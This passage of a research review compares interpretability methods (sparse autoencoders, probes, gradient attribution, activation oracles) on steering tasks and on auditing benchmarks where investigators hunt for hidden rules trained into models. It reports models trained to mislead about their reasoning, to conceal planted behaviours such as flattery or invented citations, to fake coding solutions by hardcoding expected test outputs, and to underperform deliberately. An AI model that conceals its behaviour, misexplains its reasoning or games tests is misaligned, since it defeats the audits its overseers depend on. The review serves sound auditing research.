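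A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the original instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A method therefore cannot score well by making a model repeat the concept endlessly.

Prompting was best at steering, followed by further training. Methods such as the difference in means were best at detection. Autoencoders were not competitive on either task and did worse than the difference in means on both.

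The competing methods had 144 labelled examples for each concept, while the autoencoders had learned their latents without labels. This is a real advantage, but it cost less than one cent per concept, because a language model wrote the examples for less than $0.00006 each. Wu and colleagues also took the concepts from an existing list of labels for the autoencoders' latents, so in principle each concept already had a matching latent.

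Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underrated autoencoders because language models had labelled the latents. They instead matched latents to concepts using tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose the steering strength separately for each latent. With these changes, autoencoders came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of further training that uses little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

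This shows that choosing better latents helps a lot, but the comparison also changed. The autoencoders now needed labelled data, like their competitors. Jørgensen and Hansen also removed latents that had little influence on the model's output, then kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags. They therefore tested autoencoders only on concepts that had a good latent, while the original benchmark also included concepts that had none. Someone who needs to steer a model towards a particular concept may find that the concept has no good latent.

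They also object to the prompting baseline, since developers train language models to follow instructions. Prompting is still a relevant baseline if the goal is to get a certain kind of text, because users can always write a prompt. If the goal is to find out whether a latent represents a concept, the fact that a prompt outperforms it is little evidence. The relevant baseline would be another direction in the model's activity, such as the difference in means or a random one.

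An autoencoder can also be more interpretable than another without being better at steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders and ranked them on both measures. The rank correlation was about 0.30, meaning that the more interpretable autoencoder was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared once they had selected the latents with the most effect on the model's next word. An autoencoder that beats its frozen versions on interpretability may therefore be no better for steering.

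An ordinary probe is the natural competitor to an autoencoder for detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Chanin cites this paper and *AxBench* as having raised doubts about the quality of autoencoders relative to methods that use labels. Autoencoders are at a disadvantage partly because a probe can use all of a layer's activity, while the fully trained autoencoder for Gemma reproduced only 85% of the variation in that activity. If the missing 15% contains information about the concept, a classifier that uses only the latents may do worse.

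Single neurons are a baseline that requires neither labels nor training. Researchers developed autoencoders largely because they believed that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an autoencoder should at least be easier to understand than the neurons it replaces. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study by Fereidouni and colleagues that found latents were more specific to one concept than neurons were. The size of that advantage also matters, because an autoencoder takes time to train and reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, while neurons are part of the model itself. The more neurons researchers can understand directly, the less reason they have to use an autoencoder.

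Unlike autoencoders and neurons, probes and the difference in means require someone to name the concept first. An investigator auditing a model for a hidden rule may not know what to look for, and a list of latents could provide candidates. *AxBench* does not test this use, because every task begins with a named concept.

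## Finding hidden rules in language models with and without interpretability tools

To test tools for auditing, researchers train a secret behaviour into a language model and give the model to an investigator, who has to work out what the behaviour is. The investigator is usually another language model working as an agent. People are scarce and cannot repeat the test once they know the answer, whereas an agent can start afresh as often as the researchers like. The tool gets credit for the improvement:

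gain from a tool = investigator's score with the tool − investigator's score without it

Comparing investigators with and without an interpretability tool is the same kind of subtraction as (explained AI − prediction-only), and the result depends on what the investigator without the tool can do. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also read its internal activations or gradients. If the investigator without the tool sees only a few of the model's answers, a white-box tool may get credit for finding something that asking the model a simple question would have revealed.

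### Decision trees planted in 720 models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled what the investigator could learn from the model's own explanations. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes-or-no questions according to a hidden decision tree. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten fields, such as brand, price and year. A tree of depth 1 tests one field (for example, "yes if the car is from 2010 or earlier"). A tree of depth 4 tests four fields on every branch, for 15 tests in all.

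A third of the models learned to follow their answers with a faithful explanation based on the real tree. Another third learned to give a misleading explanation, taken from a second tree that used entirely different fields. The rest were not trained to explain their answers and produced little of use when asked to.

Every investigation had the same two steps. GPT-5.1 read ten random cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other cases, and the score was the share of the model's answers it predicted correctly. Only the tool's output varied. These were the main tools:

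- Asking the model means making it continue its answer after the word "because".
- The gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to each field.
- Relevance patching (RelP) uses a modified gradient to trace the answer back to the fields.
- The logit lens translates the activity of each layer into words.
- Sparse autoencoders supply a list of active latents with their descriptions.
- Circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another and the answer.

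### The elicitation confounder

Zhong and colleagues warn of an "elicitation confounder". If an investigator could discover the behaviour by prompting the model, an apparent gain from a white-box tool may reflect better questioning instead of anything the tool found inside. They also prove a limit on the gain. Let *D* be the transcript of questions and answers, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, and *Y* the model's answer to a new case *X*. Then

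best accuracy with *D*, *V* and *W* − best accuracy with *D* and *V* ≤ √(*I* / 2)

where *I* is the information that *W* adds about *Y* for someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. If the tool adds no information, the best possible gain is zero.

The proof uses an ideal predictor that gives "yes" a probability *p* before seeing the tool's output and *q* afterwards. It always picks the more likely answer, so its accuracy cannot rise by more than the average distance between *p* and *q*. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the two predictions, and averaging over cases gives the bound.

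Suppose the ideal predictor starts with a 50% probability of "yes", and the tool moves it to 60% or 40% equally often. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The tool adds 0.0201 units of information (a fair coin toss carries 0.69), so the bound is √0.01007, or 10.03 percentage points, almost exactly the true gain. If the predictor instead starts at 90% and the tool moves it to 80% or 100% equally often, the best guess is always "yes", so accuracy does not change, although the bound allows a gain of 19 points. Because the bound only limits the possible gain, it can show that a tool is useless but not that it is useful.

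Zhong and colleagues conclude that any improvement must come from information beyond the transcript and the explanation. This is true of the ideal predictor, but a real agent can also improve because a tool helps it use information it already had. Similarly, an explanation can help people even though it gives nothing new to Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner.

### Asking the model or looking inside it

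The table gives the average accuracy for each group of 240 models.

| What the investigator had besides ten answers | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
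| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| A search for trees that fit the ten answers | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the explanations were faithful, asking the model matched or beat every white-box tool. When they were absent or misleading, the two gradient methods scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the ten answers alone. Autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable gain.

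Each average has a 90% margin of error of about 2 points either way. Much of that margin exists because some trees are harder than others, which affects every tool, so the differences between tools are probably more certain than the margins suggest.

The last row of the table is a more demanding baseline, a program that samples decision trees, keeps those that agree with the ten answers and predicts by a vote among them. It uses nothing from inside the model, yet it did better than the plain gradient on models with faithful or misleading explanations, and nearly as well as RelP on the misleading ones. On the models with misleading explanations, RelP's gain is therefore 3.7 points over GPT-5.1 working from the ten answers, but only 0.2 points over this program. The program has an unfair advantage because it assumes the rule is a decision tree, which a real auditor would not know. But its results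 show that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten answers, so part of a tool's gain could come from helping GPT-5.1 use those answers better.

RelP was still better than the program at identifying the fields in the tree. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the fields in each proposed rule matched those in the tree, counting both omissions and false additions. On the models without explanations, RelP scored 78.4%, the program 68.0% and GPT-5.1 alone 61.6%. RelP's advantage is larger here than in accuracy because an investigator can name the right fields without knowing where the thresholds lie. With trees of depth 4, RelP found the fields far better than the baseline did, but its accuracy was only 60.8%, compared with 57.2% for the baseline.

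To see why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the score each tool gave to each field in 80 of the models. Whether a field was in the model's tree accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which field it was. The logit lens mostly detected that the model was processing a brand or a colour, which the investigator could see from the question.

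The bound concerns how much a tool helps an investigator who already has the model's explanation. In the experiment's main comparison, the investigators with white-box tools did not see the explanation, so the experiment does not quite measure this quantity. The result for faithful models shows that asking the model for an explanation is a good substitute for the tools, but it does not show whether using both would be even better.

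The baseline investigator also could not choose its questions, though Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that real auditors can. With eleven chosen cases, consisting of a starting car and ten copies that each have a large change to a different field, an investigator could identify the field used in any tree of depth 1 without a tool. Even when the cases were random, more answers made the tools less valuable. On models with absent or misleading explanations, RelP led the baseline by about 10 points with three answers, and the lead shrank as the number of answers grew.

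Some of the planted trees were also simpler than intended. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the models, 60 of which had trees of depth 2 or more. For 12 of these 60, a single field was enough to reproduce every answer in the test, because the other branches led to the same result either way. An investigator who correctly named only that field could lose marks for omitting fields that made no difference.

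Wang and colleagues also ran the RelP investigator five times on one model with a tree of depth 3. It proposed a different rule almost every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averaging over hundreds of models reduces this variation, but a single successful audit is weak evidence that a tool works.

### Fifty-six models with secret behaviours

Decision trees are a narrow kind of hidden rule. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours similar to those that concern real auditors, such as flattering the user, favouring one country's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. They trained each behaviour into a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, in four ways, which produced 56 models. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained, weakly or strongly, not to admit to it.

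The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could hold ordinary conversations with the model and sometimes had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Black-box tools, such as choosing the opening words of the model's reply, made no difference when the investigator operated them itself (34.5% to 35.0%). "Scaffolded" versions, in which another language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the replies, worked much better. Success rose to 58.0% when the model under investigation continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when its replies began with chosen words.

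The five white-box tools had no consistent effect:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The average gain from white-box tools across all four kinds of model is close to zero, but a benchmark made only of the first kind would have supported the conclusion that these tools help auditors.

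Much of the poor average comes from one tool, which steers the model's activity in a direction associated with honesty. It lowered success to 22.3% because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The other four tools average roughly 3 points above conversation alone. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, were among the best. Autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

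Even the favourable result depends on few behaviours. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the version trained on documents, with weaker training against admitting the behaviour, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, 8 with an autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with either of two scaffolded tools. The improvement from 1 to 14 on this behaviour adds 5.8 points to the activation oracle's average over 14 behaviours. The autoencoder helped greatly here compared with conversation alone but was a poor choice compared with sending many more prompts, so the verdict on it depends on the baseline.

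The tools did not have equal access to the model either. A scaffolded tool could return 100 new replies per call, and these did not count towards the investigator's limit of 25,000 tokens. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle returned readings from 50 fixed prompts. An experimenter could isolate the value of these readings by giving the comparison group the model's ordinary replies to the same 50 prompts. Zhong and colleagues make the related criticism that AuditBench does not limit the number of questions or control what the model's explanations reveal.

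A low score may also reflect how the investigator used a tool, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the investigator never used it. In another case, a model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder listed features about programming competitions, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have succeeded with the same output, so these results measure the tool and the agent together.

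### Explanations of ordinary behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched replies to mostly real user prompts for unexpected behaviours instead of planting them. An agent then edited each prompt to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, claiming that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9 when it returns 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had caused it.

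These experiments provide a reference without requiring knowledge of the model's inner workings. Karvonen and colleagues turned them into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A predictor estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read the model's activations. One of these tools was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences.

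The scores below are AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Every tool would look successful if compared with chance, since even the lowest score is well above 0.5. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight search for better instructions.

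The tools' output usually included both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a link were common, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already read in the conversation.

The tools also made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. These changes roughly cancelled because the evaluation had similar numbers of true and false claims. If 80% of the claims had been false, overall accuracy would have risen from about 74% to 77%, and the tool would have appeared to help even though it had only made Opus more likely to reject claims.

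Karvonen and colleagues similarly tested the idea that such tools are good for generating hypotheses. They took four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to suggest why a model behaved oddly. They described only the behaviour to older language models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but a hypothesis is little evidence that the tool is useful if a model can guess it without the tool.

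Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to predict its own behaviour. After training on thousands of these claims, Qwen3-8B predicted how edits would change its replies much better than it had before training. But a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well after training on the same claims about Qwen. So the experiment gives no sign that Qwen's improvement came from knowledge of its own internal state.

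### Do planted behaviours stand for natural ones?

Karvonen and colleagues think tools that read activations can find planted behaviours more easily than natural ones. Narrow training can leave a concept active where nothing in the prompt calls for it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word can represent that word during an unrelated conversation. Natural behaviours have causes that are already in the prompt, such as a misleading parameter name, so the auditor has to find out which of many ordinary features mattered.

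In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on 61 small models with harmless planted habits, such as preferring Italian food. They trained each habit in several ways and made sure it appeared about equally often in the resulting models, but the tools' success still varied widely with the training method. Habits were usually among the hardest to find when the researchers built them into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's replies. The best results also generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the habit, which real auditors often don't have.

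But planting a habit in a model can also make white-box tools look worse. Wang and colleagues found that planting often damages a model's general abilities. In 19 models from the suite by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens revealed more about the habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

The way a behaviour is planted can also favour black-box tools. In AuditBench, having the model continue raw text worked best on models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs. These models had learned the behaviour from raw text, so the tool matched their training. On models trained on conversations and strongly trained not to admit the behaviour, no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 points.

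Results also depend on which behaviour is hidden. Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' race, sex and age in medical models. Three white-box tools all helped an investigator find the racial bias, but steering for honesty made the age bias harder to find. Investigators without white-box tools did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). This is the elicitation confounder in a more realistic setting.

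The contrast between Pando and the tests on natural behaviour may also be partly due to the different tools tested. Zhong and colleagues found gains only from gradients, which Karvonen and colleagues did not test. A gradient estimates how an answer would change if the input changed slightly, which is close to what their claims are about. It is therefore still unclear whether gradients would help with natural behaviour. The results for autoencoders agree across the two settings.

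### Tools for models that mislead

Supporters of white-box tools can object that asking the model is the wrong baseline, because researchers want these tools for models whose explanations they cannot trust. If the models in a test explain themselves honestly, the test covers only cases where the tools aren't needed.

Pando partly supports this objection. On the misleading models, the investigator that read the explanations scored 73.1%, less than the 75.0% it would have scored by ignoring them, while RelP scored 78.7%. Reading the explanations beats RelP by 2.4 points when they are faithful and loses by 5.6 when they are misleading. For an auditor who doesn't know which kind of model they have, it is therefore the better choice only if more than 70% of models explain themselves faithfully (0.7 × 2.4 = 0.3 × 5.6). Autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain on the misleading models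 either, so the objection doesn't support using them.

In AuditBench, white-box tools did worse than conversation alone on the models trained more strongly against admitting their behaviour, so the results don't suggest that these tools become more useful when models hide more. However, those models still displayed their behaviour, and in Pando even the misleading models gave yes-or-no answers that followed the real tree. A black-box investigator would have much less evidence from a model that behaved differently whenever it was tested. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

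Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is only a stand-in for the questions that auditors need interpretability tools to answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without mentioning it. No edit can settle those questions, whereas anyone who can send prompts to a model can answer the ones in the test directly by running the edits, for about $1 to $2 per behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the checkable questions is a bad sign for the uncheckable ones, provided that both depend on similar facts about the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

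As with the prompting baseline in *AxBench*, a strong black-box baseline is fair for choosing a tool, but not for judging whether the tool extracts useful information from a model's internals. A better baseline for that is an investigator without the tool who has the same answers and the same number of queries. A tool can beat this investigator but lose to the strong black-box baseline, as RelP did on the faithful models in Pando, and may still be worth developing for models whose answers reveal less.
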